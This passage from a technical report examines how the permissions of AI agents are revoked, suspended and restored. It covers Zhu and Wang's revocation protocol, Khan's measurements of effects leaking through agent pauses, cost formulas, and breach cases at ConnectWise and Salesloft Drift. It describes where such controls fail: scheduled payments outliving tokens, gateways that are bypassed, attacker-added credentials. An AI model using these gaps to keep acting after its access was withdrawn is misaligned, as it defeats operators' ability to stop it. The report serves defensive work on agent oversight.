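Some providers can't supply the evidence that the protocol needs. If a supplier's agent doesn't let outsiders list its open jobs, install a barrier or confirm that a job has ended, it may look the same from outside whether or not it still has a payment to make. No protocol can then tell the two cases apart, for much the same reason that no observer can judge a revocation from C0 to C3, so the verdict stays "indeterminate", perhaps permanently.

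This could be common among agents that work together through A2A, since the protocol doesn't require them to reveal how they do their work. A company can respond by giving the supplier's agent only tasks whose results must pass through a gateway the company controls. If the agent prepares a payment but the company's gateway has to send it, the barrier at that gateway is enough to stop the payment.

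The guarantee also depends on a complete list of providers. If Y exchanged its permission for an API key at an unlisted service, the verdict can be "quiescent" while that key still works.

Even a perfect barrier can't undo an effect that came before it. The protocol records a payment accepted at 10:00:03 but doesn't reverse it. Zhu and Wang treat any compensation, such as a request for a refund, as separate work that needs its own authorization. The agent that made the payment has just lost its permission, so the company has to decide in advance who may ask for the refund.

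A cascade has the same limits. It can end every grant below P, but the bank's queue isn't in the delegation graph because it isn't an agent. An operator who fears that an attacker controls P should therefore install barriers at the payment services first, where the damage would be permanent, and then revoke the grants in the graph.

### Held work after a suspension

Suspension needs the same barriers as revocation, since a queued payment can go through while its agent is suspended. The pause functions in agent frameworks often don't provide them. Khan ran 1,000 randomly generated workflows on LangGraph, each with one step that paused for a person's approval. During the pause, all 577 effects scheduled to run at the same time as that step went ahead, but none of the 331 effects due later in parallel branches did.

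Suspension also raises a question that revocation can avoid, which is what to do with the held work once the agent returns. Suppose the operator suspends Y at 10:00 with ten payments waiting and clears it at 14:00. There are three options:

- **Resume the payments as they are.** This is quickest, but the attack that caused the alarm may have added some of them, and a backup process may have paid others in the meantime.
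- **Drop them.** This is safest against planted payments, but ten suppliers go unpaid unless someone notices and enters the bills again.
- **Check each one again.** The gateway confirms that Y may still make the payment, and the company's records confirm that the bill is real and still unpaid.

Checking held work again before resuming it is the best default for payments and other effects that are hard to reverse. This takes more time, but only for work that was waiting when the suspension began. Resuming held work without another check is reasonable if the work only reads data, and dropping it makes sense if the agent can easily produce it again.

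A resumed agent may also repeat work it had already finished. When a LangGraph workflow resumes, it reruns the interrupted step from the beginning. Khan found that an action placed before the pause in that step happened twice. If Y paid a supplier and then stopped in the same step to ask for approval of the next bill, the supplier could receive two payments. Three of the other frameworks kept a record of completed work and didn't repeat it. A company can also protect itself by giving each payment a unique number and having the gateway reject repeated numbers.

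Khan built such a gateway, called SoundGate. It holds effects during a pause, discards those a person rejects, and refuses duplicates and effects from cancelled runs. It blocked every failure Khan had measured in the six frameworks and added about a millisecond to each write. SoundGate works only if every effect must pass through it, so a tool with a direct connection to the bank would bypass it.

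The company can't lift a suspension by running Zhu and Wang's protocol in reverse, because a retired version number never becomes valid again. It would have to issue a new grant under number 8, move the held payments to it, and check the authorization for each one again. That takes more work than reactivating the old grant, but it prevents anyone from resuming the payments without checking them.

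### Moving running work to a surviving grant

Precise revocation lets R keep reading invoices through Q after P withdraws its grant. This determines what R may do next, but R may be halfway through a job it started under P's grant. If the system lets the job continue without changing its records, the job still uses P's permission after P has withdrawn it.

Zhu and Wang require the system to authorize the job's switch to Q's grant, which they call rebinding. The system must confirm that Q's grant is currently valid and sufficient on its own, and the remaining work and its limits must not change. This all happens in a single step, so the job is never without a valid grant and can't use both at once. Jobs that R has passed on to Z don't move automatically. Each needs its own approval or must be part of the same step.

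A gateway that checks only whether R may read invoices would approve the move even if P's job had nothing to do with Q's audit. Where the purpose matters, Q has to state it in the grant or approve the move. If neither is possible, the system should stop the job and let R start new work for Q.

### Scheduled jobs and expired tokens

Expiry avoids the fault in Liu, Yu and Zhang's experiment because it needs no notice, but it can't stop a job that no longer checks the token. Suppose Y uses a five-minute token on Monday to schedule a payment for Friday, and the operator stops renewing Y's permission on Tuesday. The bank still makes the payment on Friday because it checked the token only when it accepted the instruction.

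Shorter token lifetimes don't help, since the payment would go through even if the token had lasted one second. A limit on the number of operations may not help much either. If a gateway counts an instruction to pay a supplier every week as one operation, that single operation can produce payments for years.

The company can close this gap in two ways. It can require the bank to check Y's permission again just before each payment, but then someone must keep the permission renewed until Friday. Or it can give every scheduled job its own expiry date and a number the operator can use to cancel it. Zhu and Wang accept expiry as evidence that work has ended only if the provider has a trustworthy clock and the expiry also covers any work that came from the original permission.

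Expiry also produces no confirmation that each gateway has stopped the agent. In Liu, Yu and Zhang's simulation, heartbeats and ordinary expiring tokens both did not meet the requirement for evidence an auditor could check. A company that must prove when an agent lost access would need to collect that evidence separately.

### Measuring the gap in deployed systems

None of these experiments measures how often late effects happen in companies that use agents. Khan comes closest, finding that effects went ahead during an approval pause in 215 of 1,200 runs of live models on unmodified frameworks. But Khan had written those tasks to create the conditions for a failure. The problem didn't arise on more natural customer-service tasks, where the models made their changes one at a time. Khan also found 13 public reports of related failures, such as repeated work and effects after cancellation. Such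 failures therefore happen outside the laboratory, but nobody knows how many go unreported.

To measure the gap, companies would need to record the following for every real suspension and revocation:

- when the issuer recorded the decision and when each gateway began to refuse calls
- how many jobs, messages and reservations were open at that moment
- how many effects took place afterwards, according to the records of the bank or database where they happened
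- how many of those effects someone could reverse, and at what cost
- how many providers could confirm that no work remained

Records should come from the place where the effect happens, because a gateway's log can't include actions that bypassed the gateway. Companies should also distinguish between two kinds of effects that occur after withdrawal. Some come through a gateway that missed the withdrawal notice, and better delivery of notices would prevent these. Others come from work that a provider had already accepted, and these call for barriers.

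Companies may see too few real revocations to get an answer quickly, so they could also run drills with harmless test payments. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) recommends stopping an agent at many points, including before it sends a request, during a tool call, and while it waits to retry. It also recommends repeating the tests most prone to timing errors 30 times, and ordering events by sequence number because two can occur in the same millisecond.

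Thirty trials are enough to catch frequent failures but not rare ones. If a company sees no late effects in *n* independent trials, it can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/*n*. That limit is about 10% after 30 trials and about 1% after 300. A 1% limit may be good enough for an agent that reads invoices, but for one that can empty an account, the company would need thousands of trials or a block enforced by the bank.

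## What it costs to restore access

When withdrawing permissions stops an agent's work, the company usually needs to restart that work. After a cascading revocation, this can require re-issuing dozens of grants that no person ever reviewed.

### The parts of re-issuance

Suppose the root revokes P's permission with a full cascade, and an investigation then clears P. The cascade ended four grants: root to P, P to R, P to Y, and R to Z. To get all four agents working as before, the company has to do the following:

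1. Find out which grants ended. If the cascade deleted the records, someone must reconstruct them from logs. P can name R and Y but may never have heard of Z.
2. Get each grant approved again by someone with authority over the invoices or payments.
3. Create new tokens or keys and deliver them to the agents.
4. Reconnect outside services. Y's bank may want a person to sign in and consent again.
5. Rebuild the chain from the top, because R can't give Z anything until P has given R something to pass on.
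6. Test that the work runs.

Rebuilding in order adds more waiting than effort. If each grant takes half an hour to prepare, the four take two hours. But if each approval takes a day, Z can't return before the third day, because its grant comes after two others.

Suspension avoids some of these costs:

| Part | Does suspension avoid it? |
|---|---|
| Finding the lost grants | Yes, because they stay on record |
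| Renewed approval | Mostly, though someone must still approve lifting the suspension |
| New tokens or keys | Only if the old ones haven't expired and nobody has stolen them |
| Reconnecting services | Usually, unless the service has dropped the connection |
| Rebuilding grants in order | Yes, if the gateway works out each agent's status from the whole chain |
| Testing | No |

### Buildkite's organisation-wide revocation

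Buildkite, a service that builds and tests software automatically, lets a customer's administrators revoke OAuth access for their whole organisation during a suspected security incident. Buildkite's *Revoke OAuth access for your organization* lists what this stops and what it leaves alone:

| Type of access | After the revocation |
|---|---|
| Integrations with OAuth access and refresh tokens | Stop until users authorize them again |
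| OAuth connections from the command-line tool and remote Model Context Protocol clients | Stop until users authorize them again |
| OAuth tokens issued without refresh tokens | Keep working |
| Personal API access tokens | Keep working |
| Agent tokens (for the programs that run builds, which are not AI agents) | Keep working |
| Browser sessions | Keep working |
| Authorizations made after the administrator confirms | Keep working |

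The revocation also removes the administrator's own OAuth access, so an administrator using an AI agent connected through the Model Context Protocol to investigate the incident would lose that connection.

Because the revocation doesn't affect new authorizations, users can reconnect while it is still running in the background. However, an intruder with a stolen browser session would keep that session and might use it to authorize a new integration. The administrator therefore has to deal with sessions and personal tokens separately before asking everyone to reconnect. Buildkite gives no figures for how long reconnecting takes.

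### ConnectWise Cloud Backup

In October 2026, intruders stole a credential belonging to ConnectWise Cloud Backup, a service that copies companies' email and files from Microsoft 365. The attackers used an AI framework to work faster, but the identity that ConnectWise revoked belonged to ordinary backup software, not an AI agent. The software still held its permissions the way many agents do. An administrator at each customer had approved broad access once, and a single credential then worked in every customer's tenant (its separate area of Microsoft's cloud).

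ConnectWise's *Latest Advisories* (2026) gives these dates:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 14 October | ConnectWise discovers the problem |
| 17 October | It disables seven application identities and revokes their credentials, which stops backups and restores |
| 19 October | It finishes resetting all accounts and credentials in the affected environment |
| 28 October | Backups and restores return for customers that authorize a new application |
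| 19 November | The last features return |

Customers could neither make backups nor restore data for 11 days, which left a permanent gap in their backup history. Full restoration took 33 days, and even then the service did not reconnect anyone automatically. Someone had to authorize the new application in each tenant and check that a new backup finished, because authorization alone didn't prove that backups were running.

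Most of this work fell to managed service providers, the outside firms that run computer systems for smaller companies. One provider may look after dozens or hundreds of clients, according to Help Net Security's *ConnectWise suspends Cloud Backup service after attackers abuse its Microsoft 365 access* (2026). ConnectWise's advisories don't give how many tenants had to reauthorize or how many hours this took. If each client took 15 minutes, a provider with 200 clients would need 50 hours.

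The published counts cover the attack, not the work of restoring access. The security company Huntress confirmed unauthorized access to 162 tenants and later found nearly 1,000 with sign-in attempts from the attackers' address, more than 300 of them successful. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft* (2026) reports that Microsoft counted attempts at over 2,250 tenants. Re-issuance affected more customers than the break-ins did, because customers had to authorize the new application even if no one had entered their tenants.

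ConnectWise also took down a monitoring service, SaaS Security, purely as a precaution. When it came back, customers had to reconnect its Microsoft integrations too. Suspended permissions may therefore have to be reissued if the provider changes its credentials in the meantime.

In a smaller case that followed on 24 November, ConnectWise replaced the keys for some of its programming interfaces after Microsoft disclosed a flaw that might have exposed them. ConnectWise had found no sign of misuse, but its partners still had to fetch new keys, update each integration and test it. As with Y's stolen key earlier, suspending the old keys would not have spared anyone this work.

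### Salesloft Drift

The Salesloft Drift breach of August 2025 involved an AI product. Okta, which sells sign-in software, describes Drift as an AI chat agent that hundreds of companies used to sort sales enquiries. Each company had given Drift OAuth tokens for its account at Salesforce, which stores customer records. Attackers stole the tokens and used them to copy those records. Okta says more than 700 companies were exposed, while Salesforce's *Security Advisory* (2025) describes possible access to the data of "a small number" of customers.

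Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, report that Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active access and refresh tokens on 20 August. Reconnecting looked easy, because Salesloft's instructions in its *Trust Center* were to open the settings, disconnect Salesforce, connect it again and sign in.

On 28 August, however, Google's investigators confirmed that the attackers had also stolen tokens for Drift's email integration. Larsen and colleagues now advised customers to treat every token stored in or connected to Drift as compromised. Salesforce disabled its connection to Drift the same day, so a customer that had promptly reconnected lost access again about a week later. Salesloft took all of Drift offline on 5 September and brought it back on 16 September, with some integrations still to follow.

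Salesloft could invalidate the OAuth tokens centrally, but some customers had connected Drift to other services with API keys. Those customers had to revoke the old key at each service themselves, create a new one and enter it in Drift.

In the same incident, Salesforce also suspended Salesloft's other integrations on 28 August, although Salesloft had found no malicious activity in them. Salesforce restored them about ten days later. In the meantime, sales staff had kept working in both systems, but neither system had received the other's changes. According to Salesloft's *Salesforce Integrations* (2025), Salesloft staff had to help each customer reconcile the data before the two systems could synchronise again. Salesloft marked the incident as resolved on 29 October, but the last customer may have finished reconciling its data on a different date.

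Salesloft's AI agents kept working during the suspension, using data last copied from Salesforce before the connection closed. Such an agent can act on a customer record that is ten days old. Any long interruption therefore creates work to reconcile the data, and keeping the grants on record doesn't reduce that work.

Salesloft and Salesforce did not report in their notices how many customers had to reconnect or how many hours it took them. Comparing Drift with the other integrations is also not a fair test of suspension against revocation, because attackers had broken into Drift but apparently not the others.

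### When suspending first is cheaper

Few figures have been published, so this example is hypothetical. Let *q* be the chance that an alarm is false, *r* the cost of re-issuing the permissions, and *s* the cost of lifting a suspension. Let *x* be the extra harm from suspending before revoking when the alarm is true, for instance because someone lifts the suspension too early.

An operator who revokes immediately pays *r* in either case. An operator who suspends first pays *s* if the alarm is false, and *r* + *x* if it is true. Suspending first is cheaper on average when

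*q* × *s* + (1 − *q*) × (*r* + *x*) < *r*

which simplifies to

*q*(*r* − *s*) > (1 − *q*)*x*

This is the earlier rule for false alarms, with the saving now split into *r* and *s*.

Suppose a cascade ends 40 grants and each takes half an hour to re-issue, so *r* is 20 hours. Lifting a suspension takes one hour, and 80% of alarms are false. The left side is 0.8 × 19 = 15.2 hours, and dividing by 0.2 gives 76. Suspending first is cheaper as long as *x* is worth less than 76 hours of work. The limit depends heavily on *q*:

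| Chance of a false alarm | Suspending first is cheaper if *x* is below |
|---|---|
| 20% | 4.75 hours |
| 50% | 19 hours |
| 80% | 76 hours |
| 95% | 361 hours |

At $100 an hour, 76 hours costs $7,600. An agent that only reads invoices may never do that much extra harm, but a payment agent could do more with one transfer. Suspending a payment agent therefore makes sense only if the alarm is very likely to be false or if nobody can lift the suspension by mistake.

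A deeper cascade raises *r*. The next table assumes that each agent delegates to three others, and keeps *s* at one hour and *q* at 80%:

| Levels below the revoked agent | Grants ended | *r* | Limit on *x* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 hours | Revoking is always cheaper |
| 1 | 4 | 2 hours | 4 hours |
| 2 | 13 | 6.5 hours | 22 hours |
| 3 | 40 | 20 hours | 76 hours |
| 4 | 121 | 60.5 hours | 238 hours |

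For a single grant, issuing a new one takes less time than lifting the suspension, so on these figures there is no reason to suspend first. Suspending first is worthwhile almost entirely because revocation cascades. Precise revocation makes it less worthwhile, because agents that have another source for a permission keep it. If 20 of the 40 grants stayed in place this way, *r* would fall to 10 hours and the limit to 36.

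Two of the assumptions favour suspension. The first is that lifting a suspension takes one hour, however many grants it restores. If a careful reviewer spent 15 minutes on each of the 40 grants, *s* would be 10 hours and the limit would fall from 76 hours to 40. The second is that people re-issue the grants. Software that took a minute per grant could re-issue all 40 in 40 minutes, less than the hour allowed for lifting the suspension, but only by skipping the human approval that makes re-issuance slow.

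The inequality also leaves out hesitation. An operator who knows that revoking access will create days of work for customers may wait for more evidence, and the attacker can use that time. ConnectWise discovered its problem on 14 October and disabled the identities on the 17th. Huntress dates the main wave of sign-ins to the morning of the 15th. ConnectWise hasn't explained the interval, and it may not have known at first which identities to stop. But an easily reversed suspension on the 14th could have prevented much of what followed.

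### The value of a forced clean-out

Some of the work of re-issuing permissions is useful, although the inequality includes it only as a burden. After every permission has been revoked, each one returns only if someone asks for it, so forgotten and excessive permissions stay revoked, whereas lifting a suspension restores them along with the rest.

The recent breaches provide some support for this argument. Cloudflare (2025), an internet infrastructure company and Drift customer, disconnected every outside service from its Salesforce account, even those with no known connection to the attack. It then reconnected them one at a time, each with new secrets and stricter controls. It also searched the stolen records for its own API tokens and replaced the 104 it found, although it had seen no suspicious use of them. Salesloft reduced privileges to the minimum each function needed before Drift came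 back online.

ConnectWise's new application may have had the largest effect of this kind. ConnectWise warned in its guidance that some tenants had dormant connections, where the backup software's old identity remained in place. Those connections would have worked again if ConnectWise had switched the old identities back on. The new application has access only where an administrator has approved it since the attack.

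The benefit can be added to the inequality. If a clean-out is worth *c*, re-issuance costs *r* − *c*, and suspending first is cheaper when

*q*(*r* − *c* − *s*) > (1 − *q*)*x*

In the example with 40 grants, a clean-out worth 10 hours would lower the limit on *x* from 76 hours to 36.

Most forced re-issuance probably doesn't lead to a careful review of permissions. Cloudflare had a large security team and a serious breach to motivate it. An administrator whose backups have been off for 11 days is more likely to approve whatever the consent screen lists. A company can also review permissions at a better time, on a schedule or before lifting a suspension, without the disruption of revoking everything over a probable false alarm.

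### Old permissions copied back in bulk

The quickest way to undo a cascade is to reload the permissions from a backup, but this loses any benefit of having cleared them out. It can also restore access that the company had withdrawn for other reasons.

Suppose the company backs up its grants on Monday. On Wednesday it removes P's right to delete invoices, which P never needed. On Thursday a false alarm triggers a cascading revocation, and on Friday an administrator restores Monday's backup. This gives P the right to delete invoices again, but the log records only a successful recovery.

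To prevent this, the administrator can treat the backup as a list of grants to consider restoring. The system would drop any grant that someone had withdrawn between the backup and the cascade, then ask for approval of the rest. Usage records can shorten the list by showing which permissions each agent had used recently, for example in the past 90 days. This filter would miss an agent that runs once a year, but its owner can request access when it next needs to run.

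Restoring the most important work first also limits the damage from a mistake. In the invoice example, the company could give R and Z permission to read before giving Y permission to pay. ConnectWise likewise brought back backup and restore functions first, then monitoring, reporting and notifications.

### Access an intruder left behind

An attacker who controls an identity can use it to create other ways in. In one tenant that Huntress examined, a ConnectWise application gave itself the highest administrator role. Within about five minutes, it had also created new credentials for two other applications, a management tool and Huntress's own security software. Help Net Security reports that both credentials were valid until 2028, so they would have kept working after ConnectWise's applications were shut down.

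The attacker had only added another key to each of the two applications. Neither suspension nor a cascade from the ConnectWise identity would remove those keys. The customer had given the applications their permissions directly, so a delegation graph would show them as independent of ConnectWise. ConnectWise warns that replacing a legitimate credential doesn't remove one that an attacker has added, and that it can't inspect its customers' tenants for added credentials.

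Each customer therefore had to search its own records before it could safely reconnect. Microsoft's sign-in service normally keeps these records for only seven days on its free plan and 30 days on paid plans. ConnectWise published its detailed instructions on 18 October. By about 20 October, a customer on the free plan that hadn't exported its records would have lost those from 13 October, when the attackers' address first appeared.

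Suspension helps here because it preserves evidence. Huntress and ConnectWise both advised administrators to disable the ConnectWise applications without deleting them, according to iTnews' *Stolen ConnectWise 'SkyKick' credential exposed Microsoft 365 tenants* (2026).

Eurasia Review's *The Global Cloud Has A Revocation Problem* proposes that companies rehearse revoking and restoring access with their suppliers. In a drill, the company would cut the supplier's connection, then try existing tokens, newly created credentials and administrator roles to see which still worked. It would then restore the service with only the privileges needed, complete a real backup or transaction, and count the work the service had missed. The drills would also provide figures for *r* and *s*, which no company in these cases has published.

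### Snapshots, forks and replaced agents

A company may need to restore the agent itself as well as its permissions. If an attacker has changed Y's instructions, the simplest repair is to reload a snapshot, a copy saved before the attack. But a snapshot can contain old tokens and an outdated record of the agent's permissions.

Suppose Y is allowed to spend $5,000 in total. The company takes a snapshot on Monday, when Y has spent nothing, and Y then pays $3,000 in bills. If the operator reloads Monday's snapshot and the system uses the balance recorded in it, Y can spend another $5,000, for a total of $8,000.

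*Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) addresses this by separating an agent's code from its authority. Each authorized version of an agent, called a generation, gets a number that the system never reuses. A restored copy gets a new number and needs new approval, even if it is byte-for-byte identical to an earlier generation. A ledger outside the agent records all past spending, so the restored Y would have at most $2,000 left.

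The same ledger handles forks, in which one agent becomes several. In Zhu and Wang's example, an agent may spend 100 units and run one copy in production. It produces two successors, and a system that checks each one separately gives both the full allowance. Together they can now spend 200 units and run two copies, even though each passed its own check. Under their rule,

total allowance of the new agents ≤ original allowance − amount already spent

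If Y split in two with $2,000 left, the company could give one successor $1,200 and the other $800. But a permission that only one agent may hold could go to only one of them.

Replacing an agent carries a similar risk if the system activates the new version and stops the old one in separate steps. A crash between the steps can leave both versions able to pay bills. Zhu and Wang make both changes in a single transaction, so no request is handled while both versions are active.

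The protocol also distinguishes replacing a generation from revoking it. A replaced generation can no longer act, but its descendants keep working. Revoking a generation stops all its descendants too, including one that was offline at the time and returns weeks later with an old approval.

Recovery after such a revocation is deliberately difficult. The descendants can't return by reloading a snapshot, because their authority still traces back to the revoked generation. The company has to obtain a new grant from an independent source, and the protocol accepts it only when no other agent in that population is active. Recovery then begins with a single agent, which can be forked again, so a company that had 40 versions running would have to build back up from one. An agent also can't approve its own return, because the approval must come from someone outside the control of whoever proposed the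 new version.

Both implementations of Zhu and Wang's software gave the expected answer on all 32 decisions they had registered beforehand. The software also passed 16 tests in which the system crashed partway through a change. But the prototype doesn't verify who sends it requests, and the proofs assume that every protected action passes through a checkpoint the agent can't avoid.

The operator also can't use the ledger to check whether the restored code is safe. If the attacker changed Y's instructions on Sunday and the operator reloads Monday's snapshot, Y will still have the attacker's instructions, even though it has a new number, valid approval and the correct balance.
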